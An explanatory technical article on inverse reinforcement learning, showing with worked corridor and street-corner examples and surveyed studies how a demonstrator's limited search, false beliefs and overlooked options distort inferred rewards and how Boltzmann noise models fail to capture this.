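# How a demonstrator's limited search and computation distort inferred rewards

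## What reward inference assumes about the person it watches

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or reward inference, infers what an agent wants from a record of what it does. It searches for a reward function, a rule that attaches a number to each outcome, that would explain the agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers use IRL when they can show a task more easily than they can write down its goal. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres this way from an expert pilot's flying. Economists have a related field, dynamic discrete choice, which estimates preferences from choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse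 Reinforcement Learning*. The largest real-world use of IRL they know of is at Google Maps, which inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips.

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must also assume something about how the demonstrator, the person or agent it observes, turns goals into actions. Learners usually make the generous assumption that the demonstrator plans perfectly, or perfectly with some random noise.

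### A walker at a street corner

Most work on IRL models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return of a course of action is the sum of its discounted rewards, which is the first reward plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on.

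A walker at a street corner is looking for dinner. Turning left leads straight to a snack bar, worth 4 to them. Turning right leads into an empty street, worth 0, and one move later to a restaurant, worth 10. Eating ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, the return is 4 for turning left and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for turning right.

Those two numbers are action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. An optimal policy always takes an action with the highest Q, so an optimal walker turns right. Computing Q requires looking ahead, since the value of an action depends on the value of the best action in the next state, which depends on the state after that:

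Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Exact planning takes only a moment in a town with two places to eat. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation, as Rawat and Rust point out, so exact planning soon takes more computation than anyone can manage.

### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write the demonstrator's policy π as

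π = D(w, r)

where w is the world model (the MDP without its reward), r is the reward, and D is the planner, the procedure that turns the two into behaviour. IRL inverts D: given w and π, it looks for an r that D would have turned into π. The learner does not know D and puts an assumed planner in its place, the demonstrator model. Misspecification is any difference between that assumed planner and the real one.

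Reward inference has to assume something about D, because if D could be anything, every reward would be compatible with every behaviour. The assumption will also be wrong to some degree, because nobody has a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour. Skalse (2025) remarks in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an account would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

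### Optimal and noisily optimal demonstrators

The paper that introduced the IRL problem formally, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assumes an optimal demonstrator. The assumption amounts to a set of inequalities, one for every state s and every alternative action a:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

If the walker turns right, the learner may keep any rewards for which R(street) + 0.9 × R(restaurant) ≥ R(snack bar). When rewards depend only on the state and the demonstrator's policy is fully known, the inequalities are linear in the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the matrix form, in which a₁ stands for the demonstrated action:

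(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P₁ and Pₐ hold the transition probabilities for the demonstrated action and for an alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, so each row of the condition compares the expected value of the next state under the two actions. Standard linear programming can then search the rewards that satisfy the condition.

Far too many reward functions satisfy the inequalities. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore broke ties by preferring rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by a wide margin, and small rewards over large ones. These rules select a tidy explanation but aren't evidence about the demonstrator.

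Strict optimality also has no room for a slip. If a walker who normally turns right goes left once, both actions must be optimal, and the learner has to conclude that the two dinners are exactly equal in value. The Boltzmann-rational model softens this by letting the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0, the walker is equally likely to turn left or right. The probability of turning right is about 73% at β = 0.2 and about 99% at β = 1, and the model approaches strict optimality as β grows. A learner with a prior over rewards can apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each reward by the probability of every observed action under that reward. A single left turn then lowers the restaurant's estimated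 reward a little instead of forcing a tie.

In maximum-entropy IRL, a closely related model, the probability of a whole route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If three routes are equally good and two of them share a first turn, this model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas the action-by-action formula gives one quarter to each of the two that share a turn and one half to the other.

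Economists arrived at the same exponential choice rule from a different assumption. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the demonstrator makes no mistakes but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a sudden dislike of rain, so the choices only look random. Under either interpretation, the chance of passing over the best action depends on how much value the demonstrator gives up, not on how hard that action was to find. The rule is therefore an awkward description of someone who stops searching early.

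### Ambiguity that a correct planner leaves behind

Even a learner with the correct model of the demonstrator usually cannot identify a unique reward function. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policies are optimal. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the learner can infer only the product of the two from behaviour unless it knows β from another source.

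Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to every transition from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These additions cancel along a path, except for the starting state's term. Every action value in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), and the differences between actions' values do not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping of this kind preserves optimal policies, and that no other kind of added reward always does.

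For the walker, let Φ be 5 in the empty street and 0 elsewhere. Entering the street is now worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and entering the restaurant from the street is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The right turn still returns 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and the left turn still returns 4. The original reward describes a person who wants a restaurant meal, while the new one describes a person who enjoys an empty street almost as much as the meal. Because both rewards give each turn the same return, observing more dinners at this corner cannot distinguish them.

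This ambiguity is harmless as long as the town stays the same, because both rewards recommend the same turn. But if a passage opens from the corner directly into the restaurant, the true walker takes it, because it is worth 10 and the street route is worth 9. A learner that has settled on 4.5 for the street and 5 for the restaurant values the passage at 5 and the street route at 9, so it sends the walker along the street. Skalse similarly found that the ambiguity is usually harmless where the learner made its observations, but too great to guarantee good results in a new environment. More varied observation can help. For example, seeing the walker use the passage would rule out the love of empty streets. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that watching demonstrators who randomise in the maximum-entropy manner can resolve the ambiguity, if they are observed under two different discount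 factors or in sufficiently different environments.

This ambiguity is a separate problem from misspecification. The true reward is among the candidates if the learner assumes the right planner, but may have been ruled out if it assumes a wrong one.

### Four reasons for the same left turn

If the walker turns left while the true rewards are still 4, 0 and 10, the demonstrator is not optimal, but several different kinds of people might make that choice.

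One of these walkers has limited computation. It knows the map and wants the restaurant more, but it looks only one move ahead, compares 4 with 0, and goes left. Shah and colleagues simulated such a demonstrator on a grid with several rewards. It sees only the close rewards and walks straight to them, never considering the largest. Other demonstrators with limited computation stop searching after a fixed amount of effort, or improve a plan by small changes until no small change helps.

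Another walker plans perfectly but wrongly believes the restaurant is closed, so the error is in the world model the planner uses. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecified models in IRL, give the reverse case, in which someone walks to a café without knowing it has shut. A learner that assumes the person has full knowledge infers that they wanted to go for a walk.

A demonstrator's attitude to risk can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose the restaurant has a free table only half the time, and a walker who finds it full goes without dinner. The restaurant is then worth 4.5 on average, slightly more than the snack bar's certain 4, but a walker who understands the odds and dislikes gambles may still choose the snack bar. Most IRL methods assume indifference to risk, so they would infer too low a reward for the restaurant from this choice.

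Finally, the walker may have left home intending to eat at the restaurant and changed course after smelling frying food. Preferences that shift with time are easy to see in choices about money. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later some of them take the $100 immediately instead of waiting a day for the $110. Shah and colleagues note that an agent with ordinary discounting would never reverse its preference this way.

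One observed left turn fits all four explanations, but they call for different corrections. The misinformed walker would choose differently if told that the restaurant is open. More time to think, or a prompt to look one street further, would help only the short-sighted walker. Neither correction would change the cautious walker's choice, and that caution arguably belongs among the preferences that IRL is supposed to recover. Limits on computation are the easiest of the four to treat simply as error, since the walker would presumably be glad to learn of the better route.

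### Three scores for an inferred reward

Researchers judge the results of IRL by three kinds of score, and a method can do well on one while failing on another.

The most direct measure of error is the distance between the inferred and the true reward, for instance the square root of the summed squared differences. Arora and Doshi warn against taking this distance at face value, because rewards that are far apart can produce identical behaviour, while rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. In the walker example, the shaped reward (snack bar 4, street 4.5, restaurant 5) is about 6.7 from the true reward but loses no return at the original corner. A reward that is correct except for valuing the restaurant at 4.4 is closer, at 5.6, but it makes the left turn look better (4 against 3.96) and loses more than half of the available return. Newer distance measures,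 among them EPIC and the STARC family in Skalse's thesis, disregard harmless differences such as shaping, and their values imply limits on how much return a wrong reward can lose.

Regret measures that loss directly. It is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy that looks best under the inferred reward, which is 9 − 4 = 5 in the example above. Shah and colleagues express the same idea as the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earns when it works from the inferred reward. Arora and Doshi describe a similar measure, inverse learning error, which uses the demonstrator's policy as the standard instead of the best policy. It agrees with regret when the demonstrator is optimal but not when the demonstrator is limited, because planning well on the true reward would then outperform the demonstrator, and inverse learning error would count that improvement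 as a discrepancy.

Researchers can calculate reward distance and regret only when they know the true reward, as they do in simulations and in laboratory tasks where they set the payoffs. Elsewhere, they mostly measure how well the fitted model predicts behaviour, using the share of actions or routes it gets right or the probability it gives to what people did. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven on withheld trips, against 77.3% for the action-by-action Boltzmann model. This is evidence of better prediction, but the test could not show whether the inferred costs of turns and side streets were any closer to what the drivers cared about, since nobody knew the true costs.

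A model can predict a person's behavior more accurately than another and still infer a worse reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small error about how the work leads to it can easily score lower. Selecting models by accuracy would then favor the wrong reward, and an assistant acting on that reward would supply more boring work.

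Testing predictions under changed conditions is not a reliable check on inferred rewards in general, though offering a short cut to the goal would reveal whether someone loves boring tasks. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy in new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls. For an optimal demonstrator, a neural-network planner that they trained jointly with the rewards, without first teaching it to plan well, predicted 72.4% of actions, the most of any method they tried. Yet the rewards it had inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. An exact planner predicted only 25.7% of actions, but its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. Several moves are often equally good in a gridworld, which can lower a planner's accuracy but does not explain why the neural-network planner's inferred rewards earned so little.

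Training a planner and a reward jointly can produce a badly wrong reward because errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. In the extreme case, a planner that minimises reward, paired with the negative of the true reward, predicts an optimal demonstrator perfectly. Maximising that inferred reward would lead to the worst available outcome under the true one.

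## How a limit on search is misread as a preference

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that people plan only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance depends on the situation. The short-sighted walker at the street corner was a simple case. A slightly larger example quantifies the errors a learner makes when it assumes optimal planning.

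### Two prizes in a corridor

A demonstrator stands in a corridor that holds a small prize worth 2 and a large prize worth 10. Taking either one ends the trip. With γ = 0.9, a prize k steps away has a discounted value of 0.9ᵏ times its worth. (Discounting starts one step earlier here than in the street corner example, which shrinks every value by the same factor and changes no choice.) The demonstrator plans only three steps ahead, so its calculation leaves out any prize four or more steps away.

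In layout A, the small prize is two steps to the left and the large one is five steps to the right. Their discounted values are 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 and 0.59 × 10 = 5.90, so a perfect planner goes right. The demonstrator sees only the small prize and goes left. In layout B, both prizes are two steps away, the small one to the left and the large one to the right. The demonstrator sees both and goes right.

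Suppose a learner knows the corridor and the discount factor, but not the value of the small prize, S, or the large prize, L, and assumes that the demonstrator plans optimally. Going left in layout A implies that 0.81 × S ≥ 0.59 × L, so L/S is at most 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Going right in layout B implies that L/S is at least 1.

| Layout | Small prize | Large prize | Choice | L/S, assuming optimality | L/S, assuming a 3-step horizon |
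|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 steps left | 5 steps right | left | at most 1.37 | no limit |
| B | 2 steps left | 2 steps right | right | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The learner infers that the large prize is worth between 1 and 1.37 times as much as the small one, when the true ratio is 5. An assistant that plans perfectly on a reward inside the inferred range takes the small prize in layout A and collects 1.62 instead of 5.90, a regret of 4.28. The learner cannot detect the error from the data, because both choices fit its assumption exactly. More observations of the same two layouts would only increase its confidence in the wrong range.

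A learner with the correct three-step model can infer less from layout A. The choice there shows that the demonstrator prefers the small prize to nothing, but puts no upper bound on the ratio. Whether an assistant should then go right in layout A depends on the learner's prior or further observation.

Further observation of this demonstrator is of limited help if it only ever chooses between single prizes at fixed distances. The most demanding test within its horizon puts the small prize one step away and the large one three steps away. Choosing the large prize there shows only that the ratio is at least 1/0.9², or 1.23, which leaves layout A undecided. A gamble would reveal more. If the demonstrator is indifferent to risk and gives up a guaranteed small prize for an even chance of the large one at the same distance, the ratio must be at least 2.

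Some combinations of layouts show that the learner is wrong to assume optimality. The test just described implies a ratio of at least 1.23. If the small prize is then three steps away and the large one four, the demonstrator takes the small one, and the learner infers a ratio of at most 1.11. No pair of prize values satisfies both conditions. But a learner that allows for random noise can still attribute the conflict to carelessness.

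### Nearby rewards look too valuable

The error in layout A is greatest when the large prize lies just past the demonstrator's horizon. If the demonstrator takes a small prize d steps away over an unseen large one D steps away, assuming optimality caps the inferred ratio of the large prize's value to the small one's at 1/γ raised to the power D − d. With the large prize four steps away, just out of sight, the cap is 1.23. The cap rises with distance, and at eighteen steps it is 5.4, above the true ratio. By then the large prize is so distant that a perfect planner would go left too.

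Impatience and temptation can inflate nearby rewards in much the same way, even without a limit on search. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who eats twice at a donut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A learner that assumes stable preferences infers a taste for donuts and attributes the café visit to noise. Their model allows for people who plan to go to the café but give in when they pass the donut shop, and it assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café.

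Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, simulated a dieter with an impulsive system that likes donuts and a deliberate one that dislikes them and wants a kale smoothie. Overriding the impulse carries a penalty, so the dieter eats the donut when it starts close by. A learner that assumed a single rational planner could explain this only by giving donuts a positive reward, even with plentiful data and the true discount rates. An assistant that relied on this reward would offer the dieter donuts. Calling that a mistake requires treating the deliberate system's preferences as the ones that count. The corridor example doesn't require choosing between preferences, because the demonstrator would choose the large prize by its own standards if it could see it.

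### Unseen options look disliked

A learner that compares the chosen action with every available action treats the alternatives as considered and rejected. If the demonstrator never thought of an option, the learner still counts the failure to choose it as evidence that the demonstrator places less value on what it offered.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In one of their simulations, a person demonstrating a route through a grid containing lava considers only routes that end at the goal square. They overlook a route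 that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere, and demonstrate a long one that crosses the lava. The robot assumes they rejected the lava-free route, and learns a badly wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar error about actions that are physically out of reach. If the learner thinks someone could have taken such an action, it may infer that they place a high value on not taking it.

When the demonstrator overlooks a hazard instead of an opportunity, the error has the opposite sign, so the hazard looks attractive. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who plans well on a simplified picture of the road that tends to leave out patches of ice, where the car slips sideways with a probability of 0.4. They gave an IRL learner the true rewards for reaching the goal and for hitting cones or parked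 cars, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discount factor.

Even the best fit was poor. The fitted driver sometimes failed to reach the goal, and it mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues picked this scenario to show that such failures exist, so it gives little evidence of how common they are. But it shows that a false preference may not even describe behaviour well.

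### Means look like ends

A learner can also underestimate how far ahead the demonstrator looks. Suppose it assumes that the demonstrator in layout B looks only one step ahead. The demonstrator keeps stepping right, onto an empty square. The large prize is beyond the assumed horizon, so the learner has to explain the move by giving the empty square a reward of its own.

Steinhardt and Evans' essay gives a longer version of this case, in which a person does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who works late into the night on a paper. If the learner assumes the student heavily discounts later rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys the long nights for their own sake. An assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

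The available data make this mistake more likely. Steinhardt and Evans point out that most behavioural records are short snapshots of many different people, which rarely show a long plan from start to finish. Companies such as Google and Facebook do follow individuals for years, but mainly online. Their logs may show a student reading course notes on most days but not the exam or the internship it led to, so a learner working from those logs can attach value only to the reading.

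Limited search can produce the same confusion even if the learner assumes unlimited foresight. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches until its budget runs out, walks to a promising place it has found, and plans again from there. An observer who expects complete plans could mistake that stopping point for the agent's destination.

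### Failed plans look like intended outcomes

When the effects of actions are certain, an optimal planner never starts on a route that cannot reach its goal. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal must therefore treat a dead end as evidence that the demonstrator wanted something else.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested this with a maze puzzle. An agent tries to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. In one animation, the agent wants the red gem, which lies behind two doors. It uses its key on the first door without collecting the other keys and gets stuck at the second. On average, the 18 participants included in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach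 it. A Boltzmann-rational learner lowered its probability for the red gem at that moment and shifted towards the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. The researchers had set the red gem as the agent's goal, so the learner was wrong about the goal and also disagreed with the participants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that machines meant to help people must understand how people routinely fall short of their goals and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". Forgetting can mislead a learner in a similar way. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and a learner might infer that they intend to keep resetting them.

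A missed deadline can look like the result of limited search when the cause is a false belief. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still submits it late. The student shows the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. Searching further ahead with the same belief would not fix the mistake. A model that allows only for random noise cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A model that includes the usual direction of people's errors can favour the first explanation.

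### Difficulty looks like indifference

People also fail to pursue goals because they can't work out how to reach them. If the learner assumes that planning takes no effort, it can only infer that they didn't want those goals enough.

In layout A, the prize that is harder to find is also farther away, so the layout doesn't isolate this effect. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, separate difficulty from distance in a hypothetical maze with a blue star and an orange star. The agent is willing to go to the blue star, but when both are available it goes to the orange one. When the maze is changed so that the way to the orange star is harder to find, the agent goes to the blue star instead, even though the shortest route to the orange star isn't any longer than before.

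No reward function makes all of these paths optimal. The agent's first choice between the stars is optimal only if the orange one is the better destination, and its second only if the blue one is, yet the effort needed to reach each star stays the same. Adding Boltzmann noise does not resolve the conflict, because the noise does not depend on how hard an option is to find. An agent that can look only a limited distance into the maze would take all three paths. Jacob and colleagues note that a single hint to move right at the start might be enough to help this agent. An assistant that had inferred a preference for blue would have no reason to offer the hint.

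Procrastination leads a learner to the same conclusion. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings an unknown reward. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. Alice waits until the last day. After watching for six days, a learner that assumes optimality with random noise is very confident that the reward is worth less to her than the work. When she finally finishes, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A learner that also considers that her preferences may be inconsistent over time never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Alice knows how to do the task and puts it off, but someone who spent eight days unable to see where to begin would look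 the same to the learner.

### When the error matters

These misreadings do little damage if the demonstrator reaches the best outcome anyway. In the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, an exact planner that assumed near-optimality inferred rewards worth 87.5% of the maximum from short-sighted demonstrators, compared with 98.1% from optimal ones. They suggest that a learner can do well on such tasks by finding the best location, which it can do as long as the demonstrator eventually goes there.

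Kim and colleagues report a similar result for people in simulated pedestrian-crossing and highway-driving tasks. Accounting for limited foresight improved predictions of participants' behavior, but the inferred reward remained consistent with the standard method's. This agreement is weaker evidence that the error was harmless, because both rewards could be wrong in the same way.

Some limits also fade with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who start out suboptimal and improve. It proves that an observer can learn the preferences behind their behaviour under some conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible under others. The demonstrator in the corridor doesn't improve, so waiting for better behaviour would not help.

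A wrong reward can also be harmless when the learner only has to reproduce the behavior it saw. If the learner infers a ratio of 1.19, the middle of its range, a planner with a three-step horizon using that reward still goes left in layout A and right in layout B, as it would with the true reward. The error does harm in layout A when a stronger planner uses the inferred reward. A perfect planner would get 5.90 with the true reward but only 1.62 with the inferred one, so it gains nothing from planning better than the demonstrator.

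In a new environment, the assistant can do worse than the demonstrator it learned from. If the small prize is one step away and the large one is three steps away, the demonstrator sees both and takes the large one, for a discounted reward of 7.29. The assistant has inferred that the large prize is worth only 1.19 times as much as the small one, so it calculates that the small prize is slightly better and collects 1.80. It would also trade a large prize for two small ones in the same place, giving up 10 to get 4.

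How often such errors change an assistant's behavior depends on how the learner's idea of the options differs from the demonstrator's. Freedman and colleagues varied this mismatch at random in four gridworlds and measured regret against the reward the robot would have received had it known which options the person considered. Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried, because the robot's beliefs usually did not shift enough to change its route. Mean regret varied more, from 0.23 when the robot correctly included every option the person had considered but wrongly added a better one they had missed, to 2.06 when it also left out some options the person had considered.

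In the worst of these cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person picked the better of two poor routes, but the other routes on the robot's list were all shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and as much lava as possible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes such reversals less likely. That advice would not help in the corridor, where the learner already assumes that the demonstrator considered both prizes.

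## Boltzmann noise as a model of limited computation

Most learners allow for noise with the Boltzmann-rational model, because a learner that expects mistakes should be harder to mislead than one that assumes perfect planning. In the corridor with two prizes, a learner using this model either predicts behaviour poorly or infers nearly the same wrong reward as one that assumes strict optimality. This happens even though one derivation of the model traces the noise to limited computation, which seems to suit a demonstrator who stops searching early.

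### Why it became the default

Early IRL work assumed optimal demonstrators, but the field soon dropped that assumption. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) recounts how several groups with different motivations arrived at the same exponential rule at about the same time. The rule allows for occasional mistakes and adds only one parameter, β.

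The Boltzmann rule also covers evidence other than demonstrations. If someone says which of two robot trajectories they prefer, the learner treats those two trajectories as the options. If someone presses a stop button, the options are the moments when they could have pressed it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in 2020 that many kinds of feedback can be treated as noisy choices, which lets a learner combine them.

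The Boltzmann model also needs little data. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, contrast it with imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward. Imitation learning usually needs many examples from one environment and may not transfer to another. A Boltzmann model with a known reward can immediately predict behaviour in a new environment, and its predictions are good if people there act close to optimally.

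Researchers seldom measure β. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or picked a fixed value by rule of thumb. But the effect of setting β to 1 depends on the scale of the rewards. If the learner scored the walker's two turns at 0.04 and 0.09 instead of 4 and 9, the predicted chance that the walker takes the better turn would fall from 99% to 51%.

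### Noise as the result of costly information

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the exponential rule from a trade-off. An agent starts with default probabilities p₀(x), which describe what it would do without thinking. Thinking changes them to p(x), and the model penalizes this change.

They assume that the cost of narrowing things down to an event depends only on the event's probability, that it is higher for less likely events, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. Narrowing down to an event of probability p must cost −(1/β) log p, for some constant β. The average cost of moving from p₀ to p is then 1/β times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much information separates two distributions. The agent picks the p that maximises expected value minus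 this cost:

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ]

U(x) is the value of option x. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each p(x), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

U(x) − (1/β) ( log [ p(x) / p₀(x) ] + 1 ) − λ = 0

So log [p(x)/p₀(x)] equals βU(x) plus a constant, which gives

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Σ over x′ of p₀(x′) exp(βU(x′))

If the default treats all options equally, p₀ cancels and the ordinary Boltzmann rule remains. Each unit of information carries a penalty of 1/β, so a high β means a small penalty for thinking. With no penalty, the agent always picks the best option, and when the penalty is prohibitively large, it keeps to its default.

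If the walker has β = 0.2 and by default turns either way with equal probability, each nat of information (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) reduces the net reward by 5. Never thinking yields 6.5 on average. Making certain of turning right takes 0.69 nats, which leaves 9 − 3.47 = 5.53. The best compromise is to turn right 73% of the time, which yields 7.66 on average and leaves 7.10 after subtracting 0.55 for information.

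If the agent in this derivation had to work out its own ideal amount of thinking, it would face a harder problem than the one it was trying to avoid. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent need not reason about its limits. It draws options at random, remembers the best so far, and stops when its resources run out. In their example, the agent draws numbers between 1 and 10 from an urn. With a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the ideal is to stop after about 35 draws.

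They prove that the distribution of the best option found approaches the exponential rule as the number of draws grows, with β representing that number. Some of this agreement is automatic, since both distributions concentrate on the best option when there are many draws. Still, the result lets us interpret β as an amount of search, provided that options with the same default probability are equally easy to find. This isn't true of the demonstrator in the corridor, which searches outwards from its position and always finds nearer things first.

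### Limits on belief as well as choice

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) extends the same idea from one information penalty to three. Its model, inverse bounded rational control, penalizes the agent for departing from its default choices, for departing from an unbiased model of the world, and for revising its beliefs when evidence comes in. Each penalty has its own weight, and the weight on choices is the 1/β of the simpler model. The other two penalties let the model describe people who overreact to evidence or settle on a conclusion too soon.

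Jarrett and colleagues tested their method on a simulated clinician who must decide whether a patient is ill. Each test subtracts 1 from the clinician's reward and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. An unbiased clinician calls a patient ill after three positive tests in a row. They also simulated two clinicians who needed only two in a row, one because they overreacted to each result and the other because they required less certainty before stopping.

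Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which modelled neither bias, inferred ratios of −2.70 and −2.60. These estimates understated how much both clinicians cared about misdiagnosis and did not distinguish between them. Inverse bounded rational control did distinguish them, but Jarrett and colleagues had given it the true reward and used it to infer only the biases. The experiment therefore measures how far an unmodelled limit can skew an inferred reward, but does not test whether the richer model would recover the right reward if it had to infer reward and biases together.

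Jarrett and colleagues prefer to fix the reward because they want to describe how people fall short of a stated standard. For example, they fitted the model to records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's study, using a reward they chose. No one knows the clinicians' true rewards, so the results cannot show whether the chosen reward was right.

### Two ways to fit the corridor

The short-sighted demonstrator in the corridor always goes left in layout A, getting 1.62 instead of 5.90, and always goes right in layout B, getting 8.10 instead of 1.62. Suppose a learner sees each layout equally often and treats each trip as a single choice between the two prizes.

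If the learner knows the true rewards, it can estimate β by maximum likelihood, picking the value that makes the observed choices most probable, which is about 0.07. With this value, the model gives a 42% chance of going left in layout A and a 62% chance of going right in layout B, even though the demonstrator always makes the same choice in each layout.

Here, maximum likelihood picks the β at which the model's average return equals the demonstrator's, which is 4.86 per trip. A perfect planner averages 7.00. So β shows how much value the demonstrator loses overall, but not which layout the loss comes from.

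More often, the learner fixes β and infers the rewards. At β = 1, it can explain both choices by making the large prize worth only slightly more than the small one. If the prizes are worth 20 and 23.1, the model gives each observed choice a probability of more than 92%. Larger rewards fit the choices even better, and as their scale grows, the fitted ratio of the large prize to the small one approaches 1.16.

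| Fit | Left in A | Right in B | Large prize ÷ small prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual demonstrator | always | always | 5 |
| True rewards, β fitted | 42% | 62% | 5 (given) |
| β fixed, rewards fitted at a growing scale | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | tends to 1.16 |

The fit with the wrong rewards predicts behaviour far better than the fit with the right ones, so a learner that selected models by predictive accuracy would choose the wrong rewards. The ratio of 1.16 is within the range of 1 to 1.37 that strict optimality allowed, so a perfect planner acting on these rewards would lose just as much in layout A.

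### Equal values, unequal difficulty

A small change to the corridor shows why no choice of β can describe this demonstrator. Suppose we replace the large prize in layout A with one worth 7.29, two steps to the right. Its discounted value is 0.81 × 7.29 = 5.90, the same as the distant prize's. The two layouts then offer the same values, so the Boltzmann model must give the same probabilities for both. But the demonstrator can see the new prize and goes right every time.

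The Boltzmann rule predicts frequent small mistakes and rare large ones because it depends only on the options' values. A demonstrator with limited search can make a large mistake every time if the search never reaches the better option, and make no mistakes when choosing between two nearly equal options that are easy to find.

Letting β vary by state helps only a little. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant with a function β(s), which could describe someone who is careless in some situations and careful in others. In layout A, though, the demonstrator reliably picks the worse of two options. Under the true rewards, any β above zero gives that choice less than a 50% chance, so the best fit sets β to zero there and predicts both options with equal probability.

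Ortega and Braun's default probabilities can accommodate the problem better, because p₀ can be low for options that are hard to find. At β = 1, p₀ in layout A would have to favour the small prize by about 7,200 to 1 for the rule to predict a left turn 99% of the time. In layout B, p₀ would not need this bias. A learner could set p₀ this way only if it already knew how the demonstrator searches, and standard IRL makes p₀ uniform.

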